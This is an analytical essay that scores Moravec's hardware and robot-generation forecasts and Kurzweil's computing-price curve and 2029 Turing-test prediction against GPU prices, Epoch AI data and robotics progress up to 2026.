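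The date depends heavily on how long computing power per dollar takes to double. Moravec put the doubling time at two years after the Second World War, 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. If $1,000 bought about 1,000 MIPS in 1999, the remaining gap was a factor of 100,000, or about 16.6 doublings. Those doublings would finish around 2016 at 12 months each, 2024 at 18 months and 2032 at 24 months. Moravec wrote that the 2020s followed from "the present rate", but a 12-month doubling time would have put the date several years earlier. He seems to have left a margin for slower growth, which turned out to be necessary.

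By then he had been estimating the brain's power for 25 years. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) gives his history of the figure. In the early 1970s he counted switching operations in the brain, the kind of method he later criticised Sandberg for using, and got 10^12 per second. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could match that in about ten years by linking a million chips, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s no such project seemed likely, and he expected a supercomputer to reach that speed in about 20 years if people tried as hard as the weapons laboratories did.

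In the mid-1980s Moravec began estimating the brain's computing power from the retina's. Scaling up by neuron count, he got 10^13 operations per second, which he expected a $10,000 computer to reach by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, which raised the estimate to 10^14, and predicted that a $1,000 machine would reach it by about 2030.

Moravec's date slipped from the mid-1980s to about 2030, partly because he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power. Much of the delay came because he stopped assuming that anyone would pay for a special machine. Between the last two versions, the goal became a hundred times harder, with ten times the power at a tenth of the price. The date hardly moved because, he explained, computing costs had fallen faster in the 1990s than he had expected.

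### Kurzweil's curve

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second (cps). By 2005 he had settled on 10^16 cps for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does, and allowed 10^19 cps for one that also reproduces the important details of every neuron and connection.

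His dates for a $1,000 computer of this power range from about 2020 to 2023. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, gives about 2020, and the 2001 essay gives both "around 2020" and 2023. The main text of *The Singularity Is Near* gives about 2020, but its appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), gives 2023. *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), in Scientific American, still gives 2020.

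The appendix contains the formula behind the later date. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

log₁₀ S = 6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00

For 2023 the exponent is 1.23, and 3.4^1.23 is 4.505. Multiplying by 6 and subtracting 11 gives 16.03, so S is 10^16.03, or about 1.1 × 10^16, just over one brain. For 2026 the same steps give 17.04, so S is about 1.1 × 10^17, or about ten brains. The curve rises tenfold in those three years, doubling about every 11 months.

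For 1999 the formula gives about 1,400 MIPS, close to the starting point used above for Moravec. It reaches Moravec's 10^14 in 2016. Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was a hundred times Moravec's, but he expected the price of computing to fall much faster, so their dates differ by less than their brain estimates alone would imply.

In Kurzweil's formula the doubling time keeps shrinking, instead of staying constant as it does in an ordinary exponential. He had plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that speed per dollar doubled every three years until 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the end of the century. He explained this with a simple model in which the power of computers grows in proportion to what people know about building them. That knowledge grows faster when people have more powerful computers and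 spend more on them. If spending rises exponentially, computing power rises faster than exponentially.

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil's figures for 2000 onwards are for the simple repetitive calculations that neural networks use, which he assumed to be at least 100 times cheaper than the work of an ordinary processor. The forecast is therefore best compared with the cheapest chips that can run neural networks.

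### What $1,000 buys

Those chips are graphics cards, which gamers buy and which perform thousands of small calculations at once. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, released its GeForce RTX 5080 on 30 January 2025 at $999, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*. By late October 2026 it was selling for $2,000, as Stockton (2026) reported in *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*.

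The speed of such a card depends on its numerical precision, the number of binary digits, or bits, it uses for each number. A four-bit number can take only sixteen values, but arithmetic on four-bit numbers is much faster. The table uses NVIDIA's specifications and the two prices. In the table's units, Moravec's estimate for the brain is 100 trillion operations per second and Kurzweil's is 10,000 trillion.

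| Bits per number | Trillion operations per second for $1,000, January 2025 | The same, October 2026 | Shortfall from Kurzweil's brain, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 56 | 28 | 180-fold |
| 16 | 113 | 56 | 90-fold |
| 8 | 225 | 113 | 45-fold |
| 4 | 900 | 450 | 11-fold |

At 32-bit precision, $1,000 does not yet buy a computer as fast as Moravec estimated the brain to be. At 16 bits, it did in early 2025, but by late 2026 the price of the card had doubled and $1,000 was no longer enough. At 8 bits, $1,000 is still enough. Eight bits is probably the fairest choice, because Moravec guessed that each connection in the brain stores about one byte, or 8 bits. At that precision, $1,000 could buy the speed he estimated as early as September 2020, when NVIDIA released the RTX 3080, which performs 238 trillion 8-bit operations per second, at a list price of $699.

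These are theoretical peak speeds. Moravec rated computers more strictly, using standard benchmark programs that also test memory. He gave Deep Blue 3 million MIPS at chess but only 1,000 as a general-purpose machine. A graphics card also needs a computer around it, which costs extra. But American consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1997, so $1,000 in Moravec's money is about $2,000 now. These two price adjustments have opposite effects, and neither changes the result at 8 bits by more than a factor of about two.

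Moravec's forecast assumed that the cheap machine would be a general-purpose computer, which raises the question of whether a graphics card should count. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, pointed out this assumption in the 1998 commentary and suggested adding reprogrammable chips to an ordinary computer. Moravec agreed that specialised hardware sometimes helps and gave graphics hardware as a non-AI example, but added that the advantage might be fleeting. Graphics chips have since become the standard hardware for AI, and without them his forecast would be much less accurate.

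Moravec's prediction for the 2020s covered memory as well as speed, and memory is a more serious problem. He estimated that a brain holds 100 million megabytes. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, about one six-thousandth of that. A cheap disk holds far more than the card, but Moravec had in mind a processor that could read through its whole memory roughly once per second, and disks are far too slow for that. His forecast has therefore been met for processing speed. For memory, it remains open until the end of 2029 but will almost certainly miss.

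Kurzweil's forecast missed at every precision in the table. NVIDIA's figures understate the miss because they count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, while updating one connection in a neural network takes both. Measured in connections, the smallest shortfall is about 22-fold. NVIDIA also advertises a rate twice as high for networks in which half the numbers are zero in a regular pattern, but the card still falls far short at that rate. Adjusting for inflation since 2005 narrows the gap by less than a factor of two.

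Kurzweil's prediction for supercomputers was more accurate. He expected one to reach 10^16 operations per second around 2010, and Japan's K computer did so in late 2011.

The $1,000 curve was also accurate for a while. Ponce, in *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago*, plotted data from Epoch AI and found that the best graphics card of 2008 performed about 5 × 10^11 operations per second for $1,000. Kurzweil's formula gives 3 × 10^11 for that year, so the hardware was slightly ahead. By 2022 the best card offered a little over 5 × 10^13 for $1,000, while the formula gives 5 × 10^15. Computing had become a hundred times cheaper in 14 years, not 16,000 times cheaper as Kurzweil's curve required.

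These figures are for 32-bit arithmetic, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) explains. Chips now run neural networks faster at lower precision, which accounts for some of the gap but not a factor of a hundred. A hundredfold gain in 14 years is a doubling about every two years, the slowest of the three rates considered above for Moravec. In the mid-1980s, he had expected 10^13 operations per second for $10,000, or a billion per dollar, in 2020 at the earliest, but in the same data graphics cards offered that by about 2010.

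TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reported that graphics card prices had risen 35 percent in three months. TechSpot's *The Best GPUs of 2026* (2026) reported that the most powerful gaming card, which launched at $1,999, cost $6,500 by late November. The computing power that $1,000 bought with an RTX 5080 halved between January 2025 and October 2026, while on Kurzweil's curve it would have roughly quadrupled.

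Companies that buy chips for data centres have seen steadier progress. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, a doubling every 1.7 years. To compare chips of different precision, it counts "bit-operations", which are operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number. At the end of 2025, the average was 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar. At 8 bits, $1,000 therefore bought 1.75 × 10^14 operations per second, close to the figure for the gaming card at its launch price.

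The same data count against Kurzweil's explanation of his curve. Spending on the chips that Epoch AI tracks rose about sixteenfold, from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. In Kurzweil's model, such an increase in spending should make computing cheaper at an ever faster rate. But performance per dollar grew only two and a half times, and most of the extra money bought more chips.

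### Later estimates of the brain's power

Whether $1,000 now buys a brain depends even more on the estimate of the brain than on the precision. The most thorough review is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He compared four approaches:

- modelling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do;
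- scaling up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, as Moravec did;
- working out the most computing that the brain's energy supply could physically support;
- using the rate at which information moves around the brain.

Carlsmith relied mostly on the first. He found estimates between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second plausible, thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and put the chance that a machine needs more than 10^21 at under 10 percent. He gave Moravec's approach less weight because the computing needed to reproduce the retina fully is unclear, and the retina differs from the rest of the brain. Some recent neural network models of retinal cells suggest higher figures than Moravec's, though Carlsmith considered them even weaker evidence. He stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on any of this.

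Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures both fall within Carlsmith's range. The next table shows what each level of computing would have cost at the end of 2025, at Epoch AI's average price and 8-bit precision. The last column gives the year in which $1,000 would buy that level if performance per dollar kept growing by 49 percent a year.

| Operations per second | Source of the figure | Cost of the chips, end of 2025 | Year in which $1,000 buys it |
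|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Moravec, 1998 | $570 | already |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | $5,700 | 2030 |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil, 2005 | $57,000 | 2036 |
| 10^17 | Carlsmith, top of the plausible range | $570,000 | 2041 |
| 10^19 | Kurzweil, detailed simulation | $57 million | 2053 |

The projected years are rough. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the growth rate is 36 to 66 percent, and that range alone widens Kurzweil's 2036 to roughly 2034 to 2039. The projection to 2053 also rests on only three years of data.

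Kurzweil argued in 2001 that even large errors in his estimate of the brain's computing power would move his dates by only a few years. That holds only if computing gets cheaper as quickly as he expected. On his curve for the 2020s, a tenfold error moves the date by about three years. At the rate Epoch AI measured, it moves the date by almost six, so Carlsmith's range for the brain, from 10^13 to 10^17, spans about 23 years.

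### Whether AI follows hardware

A date for brain-equivalent hardware is a date for AI only if hardware is what limits AI. Moravec believed that it was. In his 1998 paper, he claims that AI tends to improve at the same pace as researchers' computers. He opens *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), a chapter of his book *Robot*, by stating that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power".

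Moravec's main evidence was the field's slow progress from 1960 to 1990. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful in those decades, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, because research groups multiplied and each could afford only cheaper machines. After 1990 the power available to a program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across country. He used chess as a comparison, because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. Chess programs improved steadily while the rest of the field was stuck.

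The economist Robin Hanson objected that Moravec's examples were a biased sample. He said many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because those problems seemed to need fast computers. They worked instead on problems that seemed to need knowledge, and thought progress was slow because a program would need an enormous amount of it. Faster machines would not obviously help them. Moravec replied that these researchers had made a "giant mistake" in trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought, since most human intelligence is unconscious and takes huge amounts of both computing and knowledge.

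Moravec has turned out to be more right in this argument. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the main image recognition contest by a wide margin. It used a type of network that researchers had known since the 1980s and was trained on two gaming graphics cards. Language models later acquired a great deal of knowledge by training on text, without anybody entering it by hand. Computing power turned out to be a way of getting knowledge into a machine, so the problems that Hanson's researchers had chosen were at least partly limited by hardware.

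Hanson also argued that if progress depends on the power of each researcher's computer, a funder could speed it up by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. Moravec tested this with a simple model in which a thousand researchers, whose computers start at 100 MIPS and double in power every year, reach human-level AI in year 20. If the same budget pays for only ten researchers with supercomputers, their computers are powerful enough in year 14. He doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then, because discoveries depend partly on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". He thus conceded that hardware was not the only limit, but still held that it was the main one "under current circumstances".

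Moravec's choice of a $1,000 machine as the milestone has held up much less well. He asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million computer to develop one artificial human when millions of real ones were available cheaply. Companies now spend vastly more than that, and the leading AI models run in data centres. His own paper contained a reason to do so, which is that a robot's learning, unlike an animal's, can be copied. He expected factory computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own to do the training. An expensive computer can therefore produce a mind that does the work of any number of people, so it makes sense to buy one long before the hardware costs $1,000.

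Training also takes far more computing than running the finished system. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10^10 operations to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. A home computer could therefore have enough power to run a humanlike program many years before anybody had enough to train one. Moravec's date didn't account for this delay or for companies' willingness to pay for enormous machines. These omissions push the date in opposite directions, so if human-level AI arrives around 2030, his date will have been accurate partly by luck.

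Prices can be used to check the claim that AI and hardware improve at the same pace. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has been falling by a factor of five to ten each year. Chip performance per dollar improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year over a similar period. On a logarithmic scale, hardware therefore accounts for only a sixth to a quarter of the fall in cost. The rest must come from other sources, such as more efficient models, better software or lower profit margins. Moravec's claim is wrong if he meant the two rates to be equal.

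But Gundlach and colleagues also found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with models that cost more to run. The best AI at any time still needs a great deal of computing power, as Moravec thought. Developers' computing power depends on their budgets as well as chip prices, and between 2023 and 2025 budgets grew much faster than chips improved.

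## Hans Moravec's four generations of robots, 2010 to 2040

Moravec expected robots to develop humanlike minds over four generations, rather than as soon as computers were powerful enough. The generations would be comparable in ability to a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a person. His article *Rise of the Robots*, published in Scientific American in December 1999, put the first generation at about 2010 and the fourth at 2040. He called the machines "universal robots" because an owner could load a program for almost any simple physical job, much as a computer can run a program for almost any job involving information.

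The article's headline gives 2050 as the date by which robot brains will "start rivaling human intelligence". In the text, Moravec predicts more specifically that engineers will have built a freely moving machine with a person's intellectual abilities by 2040. 2040 is the fairer date to score because it is attached to a definite event.

The article gives no years for the middle generations. Moravec's book *Robot* (1999) allows ten years for each step. He confirmed this spacing in Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), which puts the mouse at 2020 and the monkey at 2030. The schedule dates back to at least 1995, when Charles Platt, the writer who had complained to Vinge about vague predictions, reported the same four dates in *Superhumanism*, a profile of Moravec for Wired.

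### What each generation was to do

The lizard-level robot would be as big as a person and run at 5,000 MIPS. It would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. Moravec told Platt that it would also repair cars, clean bathrooms and assemble goods in factories. But it would cope only with situations its programmers had foreseen. In NOVA Online's *Hans Moravec* (1997), he imagined one putting away the dishes and catching its elbow on the same cupboard door every time, never learning to avoid it.

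The mouse-level robot, at 100,000 MIPS, would learn to avoid the door. Its programs would include several ways to do each step, such as gripping a handle from above or from below. Separate "conditioning modules" would produce a reward signal when the robot finished a job quickly and a penalty signal when it hit or broke something. Over time, the robot would favour the actions that had led to rewards.

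This kind of learning is slow, because the robot has to make a mistake many times before it changes its behavior. The monkey-level robot, at 5 million MIPS, would make most of its mistakes in a simulation. On entering a room, it would identify the objects, look up how each one behaves and rehearse the job before touching anything. It would know beforehand to grip an egg more gently than a knife. It would also model people's moods, so it could explain, for example, that it put candles on the table because its owner likes candlelit dinners. Moravec thought building the simulator would take thousands of programmers.

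The human-level robot, at 100 million MIPS, would add a powerful reasoning program. A monkey-level robot would have to learn separately not to turn over a full glass, jar or jug, while a human-level robot could infer that liquid will spill from any open container if turned over.

### Why robots would follow the order of evolution

Moravec makes the fullest case for this order in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000). He argues that natural intelligence developed in small steps, with the animal at each step good enough to survive, so engineers can also proceed in small steps without first having a great theory of the mind.

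Moravec put perception and movement first because animals have depended on them for hundreds of millions of years, and evolution has made brains extremely good at them. Calculation is a recent skill that brains perform very badly, using tens of billions of neurons to handle about one digit a second. He also thought that a machine needed something to reason about. A medical diagnosis program works with words that mean nothing to it, so a person has to examine the patient, type in the symptoms and carry out the treatment. A robot that could already see, act and simulate its surroundings could connect such words to real things.

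Moravec also argued that simple robots, starting with industrial vehicles and home vacuum cleaners, would earn the money to develop better ones. To do so, they had to be reliable. He had found that customers returned machines that worked perfectly for a month and then fell down the stairs or got stuck in a corner, but would forgive a fault after six months.

In *Robots, After All*, Moravec (2003) estimates the pace of robot development by comparing it with the fossil record. He puts the first animals with nervous systems at about 550 million years ago, and animals with brains as capable as a guppy's about 200 million years later. By his estimate, robots had made the same progress in about 20 years, ten million times as fast. At that rate, they would match the remaining 350 million years of evolution in 35 years, by 2038.

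This argument is weak because the time evolution took is a poor measure of how hard something is to engineer. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and for long periods larger brains may not have been worth the food they consumed. Moravec also seems to have had little confidence in the result, since in the same article he allowed up to 50 years for human-level robots.

### How the schedule slipped

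Moravec repeatedly postponed his date for the lizard-level robot. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he expected computer power to increase a thousandfold within a decade and make reptile-like machines possible, which implies about 2001. By 1995 he had moved the date to 2010. His slides *Robots*, from about 2000, gave 2020, though his essay of December 2000 still gave 2010 as a possibility. In 2003 he settled on 2020, pushed back the later generations and raised his estimates of the computing power each would need.

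| Robot comparable to | MIPS, 1999 | Date, 1999 | MIPS, 2003 | Date, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5,000 | 2010 | 10,000 | 2020 |
| Mouse | 100,000 | 2020 | 300,000 | about 2033 |
| Monkey | 5 million | 2030 | 10 million | about 2043 |
| Human | 100 million | 2040 | 300 million | about 2053 |

Between 1991 and 2003, Moravec's predicted date for the lizard stage slipped by about 19 years. The comparison is slightly unfair to him, because his 1991 date was for the computing power and not a finished product, but it is a bad sign when a predicted date slips by more years than have passed.

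Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), an update of the 1999 article, returns to 2010 for the lizard-level robot, only two years ahead, and raises its computing power to 20,000 MIPS. These changes probably don't mean much, because the article looks like an old text with some of the numbers updated. It still gives the 1999 figure of 10,000 mobile robots at work worldwide, although Moravec had put the number of self-guided industrial vehicles at about 100,000 in 2003.

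In 1988 Moravec had predicted human-level robots in forty years, and ten years later he still put them forty years away. The interviewer for Robot Books asked whether the date would keep receding, as it had for fusion power. Moravec joked that fusion now seemed only ten years off, then said that his date for the hardware had moved closer, from 2030 to about 2025, and that ten years per generation was deliberately cautious. In the fossil record each step took about half as long as the one before. If the lizard-level robot arrived in 2010, steps of 10, 5 and 2.5 years would lead to human-level robots in 2027, and he did think that "vigorous young developers" might need less than 30 years.

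### What existed in 2010

Moravec expected the robot vacuum cleaner to open the mass market for robots. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 4* (Moravec, 1998) describes a "Dustbot" with video cameras on all four sides and a 1,000-MIPS computer. It would map the home in three dimensions, recharge itself, empty its own dust and run for years without getting into trouble. Moravec told NOVA Online in 1997 that something like it was five to ten years away.

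The Roomba, made by the American company iRobot, went on sale in 2002 at about $200. It was much simpler than the Dustbot. It moved about at random, sensed only what was immediately around it and could get trapped in clutter, but cheap robots with these limits were good enough to start the market. In 2010 the Californian company Neato began selling a vacuum cleaner that mapped rooms with a laser, and in 2018 iRobot added a dock that emptied the Roomba's dust. Most of the Dustbot's features therefore did arrive, about a decade late.

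Moravec also tried to make the forecast come true himself. In February 2003 he and Scott Friedman founded Seegrid, a company in Pittsburgh, to build carts that find their own way around warehouses. A customer would push the cart through the building once, and after that it would drive the route alone. Moravec expected the first product in about a year, but Scientific American reports that Seegrid had sold only its first dozen robots by late 2007. The robots pulled loads, mapped their routes in three dimensions with four cameras and ran at about 5,000 MIPS.

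So a robot with the computing power of Moravec's lizard and good spatial awareness was on the market before 2010, but it had no arms and did only one job. Cars had made more impressive progress. Several drove themselves across 132 miles of desert in a 2005 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and several more handled half a day of urban traffic in 2007. These cars were also specialised, and still experimental.

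The closest thing to a universal robot in 2010 was the PR2, a human-sized research machine on wheels with two arms, built by the Californian company Willow Garage. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, programmed one to fold towels it had never seen. It folded all 50 towels in the test but took about 25 minutes per towel. The PR2 cost $400,000, and its two onboard computers far exceeded the 20,000 MIPS that Moravec by then thought a lizard-level robot needed.

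The forecast for 2010 was wrong because nobody knew how to write programs that would let a robot quickly handle ordinary objects in an unfamiliar home, not because computing power was lacking. The 2003 version of the forecast was also wrong, since no such robot was on sale in 2020.

### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Specialised robots have since succeeded on a large scale. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 20 million consumer robots sold in 2024, most of them for housework such as cleaning floors. Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, carried passengers on more than 14 million trips in 2025.

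Amazon's success supports Moravec's forecast less than the number suggests, because many of its robots navigate by reading coded markers on the floor. Moravec regarded this method as a dead end because he thought customers would not pay to prepare their buildings, but Amazon designs its own warehouses and could adapt them to the robots, which avoided much of the perception problem. Waymo's cars are better evidence. They build a three-dimensional picture of the street, predict what pedestrians and other drivers will do, and choose a path accordingly. This is close to what he expected of a monkey-level robot, though only for driving.

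Robots that handle many kinds of objects are much further behind. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, reported in November 2025 that its machines had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts during eleven months at a BMW factory. They were doing one task in a fixed place. 1X, which also makes humanoids, began taking orders in October 2025 for Neo, a $20,000 robot for the home. At launch, if Neo did not know how to do a chore, a company employee could operate it remotely, providing some of the intelligence that Moravec had expected the robot itself to have.

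The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, organised by Stanford University researchers, measured household skills more systematically. Teams trained simulated robots to do 50 household tasks, many involving moving between rooms and handling several objects. The winning entry scored 26 percent, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. Robots have probably improved in the year since, but a score of 26 percent is far below what people would expect of a robot they left alone in their kitchen.

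Moravec's six-month rule would require a household robot to be very reliable. Suppose the robot picks up or puts down 200 things a day, or about 36,000 in six months. If it gets 99.9 percent of them right, it will still make about 36 mistakes, some of which will break glasses. To average less than one mistake in six months, it would need an error rate below 1 in 36,000.

The learning methods Moravec expected in later generations arrived before his first-generation robot did. Engineers now routinely train robots by reward, as he proposed for the mouse-level robots, and do much of the training in simulation, as he proposed for the monkey-level ones. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. It solved about 60 percent of scrambles that take 15 rotations to undo and 20 percent of the hardest, which take 26. These methods came at about the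 time he predicted or well before it, but engineers mostly use them in the laboratory before a robot is delivered, whereas he imagined a robot that went on learning in its owner's home.

If Moravec's predictions are read as being about robots that people can buy and use, the lizard-level robot did not arrive by 2010, and the mouse-level robot did not arrive by 2020. The deadlines for the monkey-level robot (2030) and the human-level robot (2040) have not yet passed.

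### Theorems before housework

Moravec expected machines to acquire spatial perception, then adaptability, imagination and finally reasoning, according to Case's (2000) summary of the book in *Progress in Robotics*. Instead, machines became extremely good at abstract reasoning before they could reliably tidy a house. AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis.

Moravec correctly expected narrow reasoning programs to be ahead of robots. In 1988 he pointed out that computers easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts but struggle to match the perception and movement of a one-year-old, an observation now known as Moravec's paradox. He also told NOVA Online that dealing with the physical world and with other people is "probably where robots catch up last". His mistake was to think that broad, flexible reasoning would have to wait for a machine that understood the physical world.

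In the 1998 debate over his hardware forecast, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), Moravec proposed evolving robots from the bottom up to create the "necessary foundation" for intelligence. He thought early AI researchers had been wrong to start from conscious thought. Language models also started from conscious thought, because they learn mainly from what people have written down, but they had the computing power that the early researchers lacked.

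Evolution could not have taken this route. An animal has to find food and escape predators before it can do anything else, so perception and movement had to come first. A computer in a data centre can work on mathematics without ever moving, because people supply its electricity. The order in which abilities appeared in animals therefore depended partly on what animals needed to survive, and engineers did not have to repeat it.

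Robotics also lacks some advantages that AI has in mathematics. There is no store of recorded movements comparable to the world's writing, so developers have to collect much of their data by operating robots themselves. A program searching for a proof can undo a failed attempt and run for days, but a robot can't undo dropping a plate and has to react within a fraction of a second.

Forecasts based on total computing power have a serious problem, because the total gives little idea of which abilities will come first or how far apart they will be. Moravec's scale assigns one number to each animal and assumes that a machine with the same number can, given good programs, do roughly what the animal does. A mouse rates 100,000 MIPS, a thousandth of a person's rating. AI systems with many thousands of times a mouse's computing power can prove theorems that no person could, while robots with far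 more computing power than a mouse still struggle in a cluttered room. Both abilities may require computing power, but a forecaster also has to ask what data exist for each skill, how quickly the machine must act and how much harm a mistake does.

### Moravec's test for being wrong

Unlike most of the forecasters, Moravec described what would prove him wrong. He wrote in 1999 that if his assumption about computing power was mistaken, people would someday find "specific animal or human skills that elude implementation in robots" even after robots had enough power to match the whole brain. Scientists would then have to identify what brains have that computers lack.

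The conditions for this test are only now starting to be met. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer designed to go inside robots, went on sale in August 2025 at $3,499. It performs about 500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, five times Moravec's 1999 estimate for the brain and more than his 2003 estimate. But it has about 1/800 of the memory he thought a brain holds, and it reaches half of the 10^15 operations per second that Carlsmith considered more likely than not to be enough. A defender of Moravec could therefore reasonably say that robots do not yet have as much computing power as a brain.

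The test also has no time limit. Robots in 2026 still lack many skills, such as clearing a table reliably or finding something at the back of a full cupboard, but engineers have had hardware of this kind for little more than a year. Moravec's figures assume efficient programs, which may take many years to write or train. If robots with ten or a hundred times this computing power still cannot do a child's chores in 2040, there will be strong reason to doubt his assumption. For now, a lack of data and reliability seems a more likely explanation for the slow progress than something in brains that computers cannot copy.

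## Ray Kurzweil's forecast that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029

Ray Kurzweil's best-known forecast is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. The test requires only a typed conversation, whereas Moravec's robots have to cope with real kitchens and warehouses. In the standard version, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine at the same time and has to pick out the person, while both try to seem human.

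### How the claim changed

According to History of Information's *Alan Turing's Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, Kurzweil estimated in 1990 that a machine would pass the Turing test around 2020, and had revised the date to 2029 by 2005. He had already named 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, and he has not changed the date since.

In the 1999 book's sketch of 2029, computers routinely pass apparently valid Turing tests, though people still argue about whether machines match human intelligence in every respect. Orf (2026) instead reports that Kurzweil expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as a person, once computers could perform a trillion operations a second. That account is hard to believe, because Kurzweil's estimate for the brain was 20,000 times higher and a supercomputer had already reached a trillion in 1997.

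By 2005 he had tied the test more closely to human-level ability. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes him as expecting computers to have the hardware and software to emulate human intelligence fully, and therefore to pass the test, by the end of the 2020s. In June 2024 he told the Guardian that by 2029 AI would match the most skilled people in most fields, though it might need a few more years for things like Oscar-winning screenplays. He expected AGI, which he now defined as AI that can do everything any human can do, but better, at the same time. He still held to about 2029 in September 2026, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

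Kurzweil kept the same year but predicted a more demanding achievement. He might not see this as a change, since he thought only a machine with full human intelligence could pass the test. But language models have now passed short Turing tests while still falling behind capable people at much expert work, so the two claims should be judged separately.

### Reverse-engineering the brain

Kurzweil gave his reasons for 2029 in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the record of a wager with Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus. He expected ordinary silicon chips to match the brain's computing power before 2020. He considered software the harder problem, and proposed to solve it by copying the brain:

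1. Brain scanners improve exponentially. Within 20 to 25 years, scanners the size of blood cells travel through the capillaries and record the connections between neurons from close up.
2. Scientists turn the scans into working models of each brain region. By Kurzweil's count, they had already done this for two dozen of several hundred regions.
3. Engineers use the models to build a hierarchy of systems that organise themselves as they learn.
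4. The machine then gets an education. Once it has basic language skills, it reads all of human literature and millions of websites, far faster than a person could.

Kurzweil argued that the brain is not too complex to copy because the genome, by his estimate, contains only about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. That is far too little to list the brain's 100 trillion connections, so the genome must specify processes that grow them, partly at random, and experience must supply the remaining detail. The genome's small size is a good reason to think that a compact design exists, but a much weaker reason to think that people can find it soon, since a short program can be very hard to work out from its results.

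The timetable for the first two steps was far too optimistic. According to AI Impacts, Kurzweil believed that the resolution of scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year, and that models followed soon after. If the number of modelled regions had doubled every year from two dozen, scientists would have modelled the whole brain before 2010. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. Nobody has sent scanners through the capillaries of a human brain.

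Neuroscience contributed to modern AI, but mostly much earlier. The artificial neuron dates from 1943 and is a very simplified version of a real one, and studies of the visual cortex inspired the networks that later learned to recognise images. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from Google researchers working on machine translation in 2017. They wanted a network they could train efficiently on many processors at once, and did not derive it from brain scans. Scientists do compare such networks with brains, as in *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a review from 2023, but they do so after engineers have built the networks, whereas Kurzweil had in mind engineers copying the brain.

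Kurzweil's fourth step, in which the machine learns by reading, was much more accurate, since language models get most of their ability from text, including much of the web. He also rejected programming intelligence "link by link", as the builders of expert systems had tried to do with hand-written rules. But he was wrong that scientists would first have to understand the brain. Anyone who judged his forecast in 2020 by the progress of brain scanning would have concluded that it was far behind schedule.

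### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

The wager was the first on Long Bets, a site run by the Long Now Foundation. Kapor predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

Turing left many details open, so Kurzweil drew up rules in consultation with Kapor. Under *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text message. Each interview lasts two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews per trial, and a session has at least three trials. The judges must not know the human candidates, and all four candidates may invent their life stories. To pass, the computer has to do two things:

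- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human;
- do at least as well as two of the three people when the judges rank the candidates from least to most human, comparing each candidate's median rank.

The ranking is the harder part because a judge who thinks a candidate is the computer will presumably rank it last, so a computer that ranks high enough will normally have fooled two judges as well. The computer passes if every judge ranks it second out of four, but fails if every judge ranks it third.

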